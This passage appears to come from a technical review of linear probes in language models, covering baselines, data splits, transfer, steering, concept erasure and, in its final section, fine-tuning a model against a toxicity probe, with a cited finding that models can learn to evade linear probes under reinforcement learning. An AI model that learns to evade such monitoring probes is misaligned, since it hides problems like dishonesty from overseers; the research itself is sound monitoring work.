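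Control tasks don't detect a shortcut unless they are designed to target it. A probe that classifies TruthfulQA answers by whether they contain a negation would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. Its selectivity, the difference between those two accuracies, would be high even though it had learned nothing about truth.

### A classifier that sees only the text

If a classifier can predict the labels from word counts alone, a probe may not need any other information. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with such classifiers on a related pair, harmful and harmless requests to a chatbot. The probes, trained on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, were over 98% accurate when training and test requests came from the same datasets. Most of the naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences, scored above 95%.

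Word counts do even better on some popular datasets. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that they separate AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, from the ordinary instructions in Alpaca with a near-perfect score of 0.992.

A probe can match the accuracy of a word-count classifier while using different cues. If both label the same 95% of the texts correctly, their answers can differ only on the remaining 5%. A dataset in which wording predicts the label less well is a better test.

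Tsatsos used XSTest, which contrasts harmless requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with harmful ones such as "How can I kill a person?". The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier. On a second test set, which combined Alpaca instructions with prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29–42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

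The size of the probe's advantage also depends on the text classifier it is compared with. A classifier based on word and character counts ignores most of a sentence's structure, so a probe could beat it by detecting a more complicated pattern in the wording that is still unrelated to the concept.

### An untrained model

Training a probe on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of a score could come from the tokens and the architecture alone. The Amber results don't include this baseline.

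The five concept pairs would probably give different results on this test. A probe for perturbed text might do well on an untrained network, because stray capitals change the tokens directly. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe for true and false statements on an untrained Pythia, and it did no better than chance, so that signal depends on training.

Hewitt and Liang cite a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman in which limiting the probe's training data helped distinguish trained models from random ones. With enough examples, a probe on a random model can learn from the tokens what a trained model has already computed, so it makes sense to compare the two models at several training-set sizes.

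This baseline doesn't rule out shortcuts that the model learned during training. A trained model can represent the style of internet forums much better than an untrained one, which could improve a probe's accuracy on ToxiGen even if the probe doesn't detect hostility.

### Splits that keep related texts together

A random split tests a probe on new texts, but it often leaves a close relative of each test text in the training set. With a 4:1 split, the chance of this depends on how many related texts there are:

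| Dataset | Related texts | Chance that a test text has a relative in training |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | A sentence and its altered copy | 80% |
| StereoSet | Three continuations of one context | 96% |
| TruthfulQA | About seven answers to one question | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that researchers split the data by individual text and kept every text. Such leaks can lower a score as well as raise it, as happened with the truth datasets. Assigning each whole question, context or sentence pair to one side of the split prevents these leaks. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) does this for conversations by ensuring that no opening user message appears in both the development and the evaluation data.

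A stricter version leaves a whole kind of text out of training. When Tsatsos tests a probe on XSTest's homonyms, such as the two meanings of "kill", the training set contains neither the harmless homonym prompts nor their harmful counterparts. A good score then shows that the probe works on a kind of prompt it wasn't trained on. However, this method provides few independent tests. Any two of the eight training sets share six of their seven groups, and Tsatsos warns that the usual confidence intervals are therefore too narrow.

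### Minimal pairs and harmless rewrites

Minimal pairs remove any cue that both texts share. In three of the four test sets that Checkervarty uses for harmful replies, each user prompt appears once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, so a probe that recognised only the topic of the prompt would score at chance. But the probe can still use anything that differs between the two replies. Similarly, if an insult is paired with a polite rewrite, a probe could tell them apart by the rude words alone.

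Researchers can also remove the concept and keep the suspected shortcut. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious requests while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then gave these harmless requests to probes trained on the originals and on ordinary instructions. The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of them as harmless.

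After GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions of two datasets, the probes classified 83–100% of the paraphrases correctly. The researchers conclude that the probes had relied on the phrasing typical of malicious requests. The probes also wrongly flagged 40–80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so single words such as "kill" affected the results as well.

Some of the errors may come from the rewriting. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to pick similar-sounding replacements, and one of their examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Strange sentences like this differ from both training classes, and paraphrasing may have helped partly by making them sound normal. The experiment is still good evidence that these probes used phrasing. It is weaker evidence about what a probe could detect with better training data, because phrasing predicted the label in the data used to train these probes.

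### Tests on new datasets

Testing on a different dataset can reveal a shortcut that nobody has identified, if the shortcut doesn't also work there. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca's harmless instructions and one of two sets of harmful requests, then tested them on three new datasets. The table gives the range across seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

| Test data | Content | Trained with BeaverTailsEval | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions |
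|---|---|---|---|
| Same datasets as training | Both classes | 99.2–100% | 98.8–99.4% |
| Dolly | Harmless only | 79.2–87.6% | 89.0–95.2% |
| HarmBench | Harmful only | 10.5–30.5% | 0–7.5% |
| AdvBench | Harmful only | 12.1–43.4% | 0.4–15.2% |

Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on the harmless set and by 56 to 99 points on the harmful ones. The choice of layer made little difference. In the three models where the researchers compared layers, accuracy on AdvBench was 23–46% whether they used the first, a middle or the last layer. Probes on base models did about as badly as probes on chat models, so the problem could also affect probes on a base model such as Amber.

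But each new test set contains only one class, so these accuracies depend heavily on the threshold. Suppose that on new data, harmful requests score −1 on average and harmless ones −5, with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at zero, the probe would catch only 16% of the harmful requests, yet its AUC would be 0.998, and lowering the threshold to −3 would fix nearly all its mistakes. If harmful and harmless requests both averaged −1, the probe would also catch 16% of the harmful ones, but its AUC would be 0.5 and no threshold would separate them.

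The published figures show that a threshold shift alone can't explain the errors in some cases. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless requests than of HarmBench's harmful ones, though some of the differences are small. In the clearest case, a probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. Each flagged Dolly request must have scored higher than every HarmBench request, so the AUC on a mixture of the two can't exceed 0.90 and could be far lower. Reporting the AUC on mixed sets would have shown how much of the loss a new threshold could recover.

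*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tried such a correction after fine-tuning had changed the model. Resetting the threshold with harmless prompts alone raised the average of the two classes' accuracies from 0.602 to 0.713. This still left many errors, and a shift caused by new data may behave differently from one caused by fine-tuning.

The worst results may be due to the form of the prompts. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench contain mostly instructions. A probe that separated questions from instructions would do well on its training datasets but classify almost everything in AdvBench as harmless.

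### Does more varied training data help?

A probe is less likely to rely on phrasing or format if these predict the label in only some of the training datasets. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Junteng Liu et al., 2024) found that the variety of training datasets mattered more for truth probes than the number of examples. Checkervarty notes that the probes in that study were as accurate with 10 examples per dataset as with 800.

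Varied training conversations help probes for some concepts more than others. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation at a time and tested them on the other kinds. Each probe scores every token linearly and takes a weighted average of the scores. Language models wrote the synthetic conversations, and the real ones came from existing datasets.

| Concept | AUC on other kinds, synthetic | AUC on other kinds, real |
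|---|---|---|
| The situation is high-stakes | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| The reply could harm a person | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| The reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Training on one kind of conversation was almost enough for a probe to recognize high-stakes situations in the other kinds. A probe for following instructions needed examples of nearly every kind, because training on unjustified refusals, for example, does little to help it detect answers that contradict a document. Researchers could run the same test on the groups in ToxiGen or the types of information in ConfAIde to see how well a probe trained on one group or type works on the others.

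Truth probes trained on other data sometimes outperform probes trained on the target data. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that, in Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple factual statements generally had a higher AUC on MMLU, a set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. So a narrow training set can be good enough if it isolates the concept well.

Against this, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* reports that truth probes often fail to transfer and have nearly perpendicular weights. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* shows why the angle between weights can mislead. It replaces the ordinary cosine similarity of two probes, w_A and w_B, with

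w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This ignores differences between the probes in directions where the activations barely vary. Take w_A = (1, 10) and w_B = (1, −10). Their ordinary similarity is −0.98, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But if the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.0001, independently of each other, the adjusted similarity is 0.98, and the two probes give almost the same scores.

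Across pairs of datasets, the adjusted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The adjusted measure can't replace a transfer test, because computing it requires a probe trained on each dataset.

More varied training data doesn't reliably improve every kind of detector. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) added more diverse safety data when training guard models, which are whole language models fine-tuned as classifiers. This consistently improved detection of scheming but had little or even a negative effect on some other test sets. Guard models can fit far more complicated patterns than linear probes, so the result may not apply to probes.

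Probes can also be tested on a different model instead of different data. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to later versions that developers had trained to chat or to reason step by step. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. So for harmful requests, results from a base model can hold after further training. This isn't true of every concept, since transfer between sycophancy and other kinds of truth is weaker in chat models.

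### Does a larger hidden size make concepts easier to separate?

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, compared models with different hidden sizes (the number of entries in an activation) on prompts describing positive and negative emotional situations. They tested their probes on emotions absent from the training set, which is a stricter test than a random split. Accuracy was clearly higher in models with a hidden size above about 2,000 than in smaller models.

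Cover's theorem doesn't explain this, because extra dimensions make it easier to fit the training texts, not to classify new ones. They can even make overfitting worse. For probes with weights of limited size L, Teo and colleagues derive a bound on how well a probe can fit random labels, which grows in proportion to

L√(D/N),

where D is the hidden size and N the number of training texts. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions doubles this bound unless the training set also becomes four times as large. Better accuracy on new emotions despite this suggests that the larger models represent emotion in a more linear way.

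Teo and colleagues conclude that a model needs a large enough activation space to represent abstract concepts linearly. But their larger models also had more parameters and came from different families, so they may simply have understood the prompts better. To isolate the effect of the activation space's size, researchers would have to train models that differ only in that size. The paper's plots are weaker evidence than its probes because they show activations along only the two directions with the most variance, and classes that overlap in the plot could still be separable along another direction.

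### Which checks have researchers reported for the five pairs?

Qian and colleagues report held-out accuracy on random splits and a replication on a second model, but no control task, text-only classifier, grouped split or new dataset. They also trained a model from random weights, but describe using it only for the mutual-information measurements. Other researchers have run some of these checks on related probes, mostly for true and false statements. In the table, a dash means that none of the main studies of that pair reports the check.

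| Pair | Control task | Text-only classifier | Untrained model | Grouped split | Matched texts | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false | – | Namjoo and colleagues; *How High Is 0.6?* | Ravfogel and colleagues | Kenneth Li and colleagues | Marks and Tegmark | Marks and Tegmark; Poulis and colleagues |
| Toxic and non-toxic | – | – | – | – | *DESTEIN*; Palit and colleagues | Wang, Sudhakar and Ji |
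| Biased and fair | – | – | – | Hai and Li, for group mentions only | Hai and Li, for group mentions only | – |
| Privacy-respecting and privacy-violating | – | – | – | – | Wang, Xiong and Shu | Wang, Xiong and Shu |
| Clean and perturbed | – | – | – | – | Part of the dataset's design | – |

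## Does the model use the direction that the probe finds?

Researchers test this by changing the activations and checking whether the model's output changes, because probe accuracy can't settle the question. Adding a truth or toxicity direction changes what models write, sometimes by a lot. It is less clear that the change works through the concept itself, and the evidence for the fairness direction is weak. Qian and colleagues report gains from steering for only three of their five pairs: truth, toxicity and fairness.

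### Information that a model has no use for

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks on a task where a particular feature was useless, then checked whether a probe could still find it. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version, they used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with any decision. A probe for tense was still 82.8% accurate on one network trained on these pairs, compared with 82.9% on a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs with mixed tenses.

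Much of this information came from the pre-trained word vectors that the networks started with. When the same kind of network started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to 63.1% with past-tense training and 63.8% with mixed tenses. Both figures are still above the 50% expected from guessing, and whether tense was useful again made almost no difference.

The researchers also built an artificial task in which a network had to say whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings. The "c" had nothing to do with the answer, yet a probe detected it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less information about the "c", perhaps because they had less capacity.

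These probes were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers, and the models were much simpler than Amber. Amber also learned a broader task, predicting all kinds of text, so information about toxicity or truth probably helps it predict some of that text. The question for the five pairs is therefore whether the information affects a specific behaviour, such as giving a false answer.

### Adding a direction

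Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to the activation h while the model generates text:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. In an invented example, activations lie around (1, 2) for true statements and around (−1, −2) for false ones. The rest of the model uses only the first coordinate and gives a truthful answer when that coordinate is above zero. A probe could separate the statements perfectly with either coordinate. The table shows what happens to the activation (−1, −2) when α = 1.

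| Vector added | New activation | Probe on the second coordinate | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −2) | False | Untruthful |
| (0, 4) | (−1, 2) | True | Untruthful |
| (2, 4), the difference of means | (1, 2) | True | Truthful |

Adding (0, 4) changes the probe's classification but not the model's answer, because the model doesn't use the second coordinate. The difference of means works because it covers every coordinate in which the classes differ on average, including the one the model uses.

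The same ambiguity arises with real probes. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* trained ten toxicity probes on separate sets of 500 responses from one model. The average cosine similarity between their weights was only 0.25, or an angle of about 76 degrees. Many directions separate toxic from non-toxic text, so the model may still use information about toxicity even if an intervention on one of them fails.

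In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) compared several directions in LLaMA-7B. They trained a probe on each attention head's output for TruthfulQA answers and selected the heads with the most accurate probes. As the model generated each token, they added ασθ to the output of these heads, where θ is the chosen direction and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. They tuned the strength, α, separately for each direction. They measured the loss on ordinary web text.

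| Direction | α | Truthful answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.6% | 2.16 |
| Random | 20 | 32.3% | 2.19 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 36.3% | 2.21 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 45.1% | 2.41 |

The difference of means did much better than the probe weights, as in the two-dimensional example. The random direction hardly helped, so a disturbance of this size isn't enough to make LLaMA more truthful. But it disturbed the model much less, raising the loss by 0.03 instead of 0.25. A stricter control would strengthen the random direction until it raised the loss by the same amount.

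The shifts were also very large. The best head's probe was 83.3% accurate. If the scores follow bell curves, that accuracy means that true and false answers differ by less than two standard deviations on average. A shift of 20 standard deviations is more than ten times this gap, so it moves activations far outside the range that LLaMA normally produces. Pushing in this direction can make answers more truthful, but this doesn't show that ordinary variation along it determines whether LLaMA answers truthfully.

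### Steering AmberChat

Qian and colleagues steered AmberChat with the difference in mean activations between two classes of labelled text at one layer. They took the activations from either AmberChat itself or a checkpoint halfway through Amber's pre-training. Using the checkpoint tests whether a direction from that stage still works after the later training.

The model did use the direction for truth. A fine-tuned GPT-3 judged 39.3% of AmberChat's TruthfulQA answers truthful without steering, 73.2% with steering along the checkpoint's direction, and 69.8% with steering along AmberChat's own. On about 407 test questions, the two directions differ by only 14 answers, which could be due to chance, but the improvement over the unsteered model is far too large for that. Fine-tuning all of AmberChat's weights on true answers raised the share to only 42.3%.

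Steering at a strength of 0.5 also cut the share of toxic outputs by about half, with almost no change in perplexity. Since v is the full difference between the mean activations for toxic and non-toxic text, a strength of 0.5 moves the activations by half that difference. This shift is much closer to normal variation than the shifts in LLaMA, provided that the checkpoint's activations are about as large as AmberChat's. Much stronger steering made AmberChat repeat itself or write gibberish.

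The fairness direction had a smaller effect. Accuracy on two-choice questions about StereoSet rose from 53.8% to 58.0% with the checkpoint's direction and to 58.3% with AmberChat's own.

Qian and colleagues repeated two of these tests on a version of OLMo-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, using directions from its 279th checkpoint. Truthful answers rose from 46.7% to 67.1%, and StereoSet accuracy from 54.7% to 57.9%. So the gain in truthful answers isn't specific to Amber, although both models were tested on TruthfulQA.

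Each direction also changed scores that it wasn't meant to change. The table shows the results for AmberChat using directions from the halfway checkpoint. The first row is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative answers, so a high score requires both.

| Measure | Unsteered | Truth direction | Fairness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful × informative | 37.3% | 68.4% | 28.5% |
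| Toxic outputs (lower is better) | 9.2% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| ConfAIde, privacy questions | 50.6% | 61.8% | 50.6% |
| StereoSet, fairness questions | 53.8% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| SST-2 with altered letters | 57.6% | 52.3% | 53.9% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 36.6% | 33.6% | 35.2% |

Qian and colleagues interpret the losses as trade-offs between different kinds of trustworthiness, but some of the changes may be noise. The published SST-2 accuracies are consistent with a test set of 436 sentences, so each has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, and the 5.3-point drop under truth steering is not conclusive. The fall in truthfulness under fairness steering is larger. A direction that makes answers less truthful while improving scores on stereotype questions probably contains more than a representation of stereotypes.

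### Does steering work through the concept?

A model can become more "truthful" on TruthfulQA by avoiding false claims, without knowing the right answers. Qian and colleagues give an example about a penny dropped from the Empire State Building. At the unsteered model's perplexity of 4.5, the answer was that the penny would injure you. At 5.4, still under the limit of 6 that they considered acceptable, the answer was that "you would not be able to answer this question". The second answer avoids the popular false claim but isn't useful.

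Qian and colleagues guarded against this with a second judge, which rated 93.4% of the answers as informative, compared with 94.8% before steering. This makes it unlikely that AmberChat refused to answer most questions. But the second judge is also a fine-tuned GPT-3, and they don't report how it rated answers like the one about the penny. Li and colleagues observed the trade-off directly in LLaMA, which answered "I have no comment" more often as they increased the strength.

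Another possibility is that the direction encourages denial. True answers in TruthfulQA open with a negation more often than false ones, so the difference of means could push the model towards "No" whatever the question. Tests on other datasets help to check this. Li and colleagues applied their TruthfulQA directions, without further tuning, to questions from three other sources:

| Dataset | LLaMA-7B | With steering |
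|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| MMLU | 35.7% | 40.2% |

For the first two datasets, the model had to rank the correct answer above a plausible false one written by GPT-4. General denial shouldn't help much with these questions, so the gains suggest that the direction represents more than denial. The gains are small, though, and truth steering lowered AmberChat's MMLU score by 3 points. The two studies used different models and changed them at different places, so they don't show which of these effects is more typical.

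The StereoSet score measures whether AmberChat recognises stereotypes, not whether it avoids them. The gain is hard to interpret even as a measure of recognition, because steering adds the same vector to the activations for every text. If the later computation is roughly linear, every text's score moves by about the same amount. That shift could raise the StereoSet score by correcting a tendency to give one answer too often, without improving how the model ranks the texts.

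Suppose a model answers "stereotype" whenever a text's score is above zero. Stereotypes score 3 on average and other texts score 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The model calls almost everything a stereotype and is right 58% of the time. Subtracting 2 from every score raises its accuracy to 84%, although the two groups' scores are as far apart as before. AmberChat's gain could be a smaller correction of this kind. Researchers could check by reporting how often the model gave each answer, or by comparing the AUC before and after steering.

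Chance and tuning could also account for part of the gain. The published StereoSet accuracies fit a test of 976 questions, so steering produced 41 more correct answers. That is about 1.9 standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent. Qian and colleagues also searched for the best layer and steering strength, after excluding settings with high perplexity. They computed the vectors from separate development texts, but don't say which texts they used to choose among the settings. If they used the test questions, the best setting would look better than it is.

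"Linear Probes for Opposing Trustworthiness Concepts in Language Models" reports no random-direction control for any of its five pairs. For truth, results with random directions in LLaMA suggest that such a control would show little effect. For the StereoSet questions, a small shift might be enough to correct a biased answer, so some random directions could plausibly work almost as well as the fairness direction.

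Across checkpoints, Qian and colleagues also found what they describe as a relatively strong linear correlation between a checkpoint's probe accuracy and AmberChat's performance when steered with that checkpoint's direction. They suggest that the difference of means may become useful for steering once the classes are linearly separable. But many things change together during pre-training. For example, later checkpoints are more similar to AmberChat, so their directions should transfer better regardless of probe accuracy. The correlation would be better evidence that separability matters if it also held among the later checkpoints, where accuracy only fluctuates.

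### The gap between activations and answers

A model can give false answers even when a probe can tell true answers from false ones. In LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues found that probes on TruthfulQA were 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's answers. They take this as a sign that the model contains information that its answers don't reflect, and they designed their intervention to close the gap.

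However, the two accuracies measure different tasks. The probe classifies a complete answer as true or false, while the model has to produce a true answer itself. A student may recognise the right date of a battle without being able to recall it. The dataset has an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so a probe that labelled every answer false would be right 56% of the time. The model has no comparable baseline from guessing. The probe can also gain accuracy from differences in wording between true and false answers, which wouldn't help the model to write a true one.

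The model may also give false answers because pre-training rewards it for predicting the text that is likely to come next. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that models use information about truth to predict that more false claims will follow earlier ones. If so, a model could use the truth direction and still give false answers.

Prompting provides further evidence that the answers don't show everything the model can do. When Li and colleagues showed LLaMA example questions with good answers, the share of truthful answers rose from 31.6% to 49.5%. Steering with a similar amount of data gave 49.1%, and combining the two gave 53.5%. Like steering, the examples leave the weights unchanged, so LLaMA must already have been able to answer more truthfully than it did with the original prompt.

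Similarly, AmberChat without steering scored close to chance on the privacy and StereoSet questions, although the probes could separate the corresponding texts in Amber. These results come from different models as well as different tasks. Qian and colleagues' main probe results are for the pre-training checkpoints, and fine-tuning could have changed the representations. Probing AmberChat on the exact prompts it answered would remove the difference between models.

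The privacy score also seems to depend heavily on how AmberChat handles two-choice questions. Qian and colleagues fine-tuned it on true answers to TruthfulQA using LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. Its accuracy on the privacy questions rose from 50.6% to 64.1%, although the training was unrelated to privacy. The training probably changed how AmberChat chose between the options rather than teaching it contextual integrity. If so, the original score understated what it could do.

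### Removing a direction

Steering can show that a direction can influence the output. To test whether the model relies on that direction, researchers remove the information it encodes and see whether the model gets worse. Yanai Elazar and colleagues developed this approach in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They erased a property from BERT's activations, ran the rest of the model on the edited activations, and measured how its word predictions changed. They found that a property could be easy to probe without being important for these predictions.

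Their erasure method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe, deletes the direction of the probe's weights from every activation, and repeats with new probes. It often needs many rounds because deleting one probe's direction doesn't remove every difference between the classes.

The toxic and non-toxic example from the explanation of logistic regression shows why. The difference of means is d = (2, 0), and the ideal weights are w = (7, −5). Deleting the direction of w reduces the distance between the class means from 2 to 1.16, so a new probe can still use the remaining difference. A second round deletes the only remaining dimension, which leaves no information in the activations.

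*LEACE* (2023) avoids this by proving what erasure has to achieve. A linear classifier trained with a convex loss, such as logistic regression, can't do better than ignoring the activations if and only if every class has the same mean. The method (least-squares concept erasure) makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. Its general formula is

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

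where μ is the overall mean. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part correlated with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For two classes, this simplifies to

x′ = x − [w·(x − μ)/(w·d)] d, with w = Σ⁻¹d.

LEACE subtracts a multiple of the difference of means, and the ideal probe's score determines that multiple. In the example, μ is zero and w·d is 14. The activation (1, −1) has a score of 12, so LEACE subtracts 12/14 of the difference of means, (2, 0), and leaves (−0.71, −1).

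| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | (−1, −2) | (−1.43, −2) |
| Toxic | (1, −1) | (−0.71, −1) |
| Toxic | (3, 3) | (2.14, 3) |
| Non-toxic | (1, 2) | (1.43, 2) |
| Non-toxic | (−1, 1) | (0.71, 1) |
| Non-toxic | (−3, −3) | (−2.14, −3) |

Both classes now average (0, 0), and a logistic regression fitted to these points would give both coordinates a weight of zero. Setting the first coordinate to zero would also have made the means equal, but with an average squared change of 3.67 instead of 1.29.

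Even perfect linear erasure can leave information behind. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still have an AUC above 0.5 when the class means are equal. For example, ranking the six edited texts by their second coordinate gives an AUC of 5/9, or about 0.56. Non-linear information can be much stronger. In the earlier example with the toxic texts at two opposite corners of a square, the means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing.

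Later layers could use information about a concept that linear erasure leaves behind, because feed-forward networks are non-linear. In a related result from 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found that debiased word vectors still contained gender information. If a model's behaviour doesn't change after erasure, the model may still be using the concept in another form.

### What happens when researchers erase grammar or gender

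Erasure can also damage useful parts of the activations that are unrelated to the concept. *LEACE* reports that Abhinav Kumar, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma showed this for INLP in 2022. A drop in performance might then come from this damage instead of the missing concept.

*LEACE* repeats an amnesic probing experiment on parts of speech in BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a probe could still predict the part of speech better than by always choosing the most common one. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. Erasing the feature with INLP harmed word prediction most at layer 6. With LEACE, the harm was mild until layer 8 and largest at layer 11. Earlier work had found that probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers, so the layer where a probe does best isn't necessarily the one where the information matters most. Researchers therefore can't infer from the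 high accuracy of probes in Amber's middle layers where to look for an effect on its output.

The researchers then used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information at the input to every layer of larger models. As a control, they removed the same number of random dimensions. LLaMA-7B's prediction error was 0.69 bits per byte before erasure and stayed there under the random control, but rose to 1.73 after LEACE. The model therefore relied on something that LEACE removed and random erasure didn't. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

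In Pythia-6.9B, erasing part of speech at every layer with LEACE raised the error from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 of a baseline that uses only how often each token occurs. A model that had lost only grammatical information should still be able to use these frequencies, so the erasure must have disrupted other computations too. Even with LEACE, the increase in error therefore doesn't measure only how much the model uses grammar.

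*LEACE* also tested gender in a task related to hiring, predicting people's professions from short biographies. A classifier took BERT's final activations as input. The paper measured bias in each profession as the difference between the share of women and the share of men whose profession the classifier identified correctly. If it identified 90% of female nurses but 70% of male nurses, the gap for nurses would be 0.2. The table gives the root mean square of this gap across all professions.

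| Activations and classifier | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Gender erased | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Gender erased, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasing gender reduced the gap by more than half with little loss of accuracy, so the classifier had been using gender information. But refitting the classifier on the edited activations undid about two-thirds of the improvement. One reason could be that LEACE makes the average activations of women and men equal across the whole dataset, but not within each profession.

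Suppose female nurses average 1 on some coordinate and male nurses −1, while female engineers average −1 and male engineers 1. If the groups are equal in size, women and men average zero overall, so LEACE does not change this coordinate. A classifier that gives it a positive weight for "nurse" will still recognise more female nurses than male ones. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes the global condition, that women and men have equal averages overall, from a stricter one that applies within each category of the task.

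The experiment shows what a classifier does with BERT's activations, not whether a language model uses its own gender direction when it makes a decision. To test that with the job applications signed "Daniel" and "Danielle", researchers would have to remove the gender direction from the model's activations as it reads them, then see whether the difference between its ratings shrinks. They would also need to remove a random direction for comparison and check that the model can still tell strong applications from weak ones.

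### Training a model against a probe

Developers could also use a probe's score during training, rewarding the model for activations that the probe scores as non-toxic. The model might then learn to avoid detection while still writing toxic text. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* tested this by having Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter model with no safety training, respond to toxic internet comments.

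One method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another. For each comment, the model wrote five responses. A probe scored each response's toxicity from its activations, and the training made the lowest-scoring response more likely and the highest-scoring one less likely. For comparison, the study also used a text classifier to choose the responses. It then tested held-out probes, which had been trained on the original model but not used for DPO, and new probes trained on the changed model.

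| Who chose the responses | Toxic responses | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

All three versions were less toxic than the original model (23%), and toxicity stayed easy to detect after training against probes. The paper suggests that DPO encourages the model to keep the features that distinguish good from bad responses. A simpler explanation is that this method creates little incentive to hide toxicity from the probe. The probe only selects the responses, so training changes what the model writes but never directly rewards a lower probe score.

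It is less certain that probes preserve detectability better than the text classifier does, because the study used one training run per condition and 100 test comments. If the AUCs come from the same 100 responses, only 11 of the classifier-trained model's responses were toxic, and its AUC of 0.770 would have a standard error of about 0.09.

The second method acted more directly on the activations. It trained the model to imitate toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity estimate to the loss as a penalty. Without the penalty, this training raised the share of toxic responses from 22% to 38%. With it, the share was 35%. The probe used in training had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. New probes reached 0.973. According to the paper, training lowered the probe's scores but mostly kept their order, so a new threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

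If toxic writing depended strongly on this probe's direction, penalising that direction should have reduced toxicity more. Making the penalty up to a thousand times stronger had no consistent effect either. The model may have lowered its score along this direction while using others to write the same kind of text. That would fit the low similarity between probes trained on different responses.

These results may not hold under stronger pressure. The paper cites work by Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner, who found in 2025 that models can learn to evade linear probes during reinforcement learning. Toxicity is also easy to see in the output, so developers would notice if a model had only learned to evade the probe. This would be harder to notice with dishonesty, because the probe might be the main evidence of a problem.
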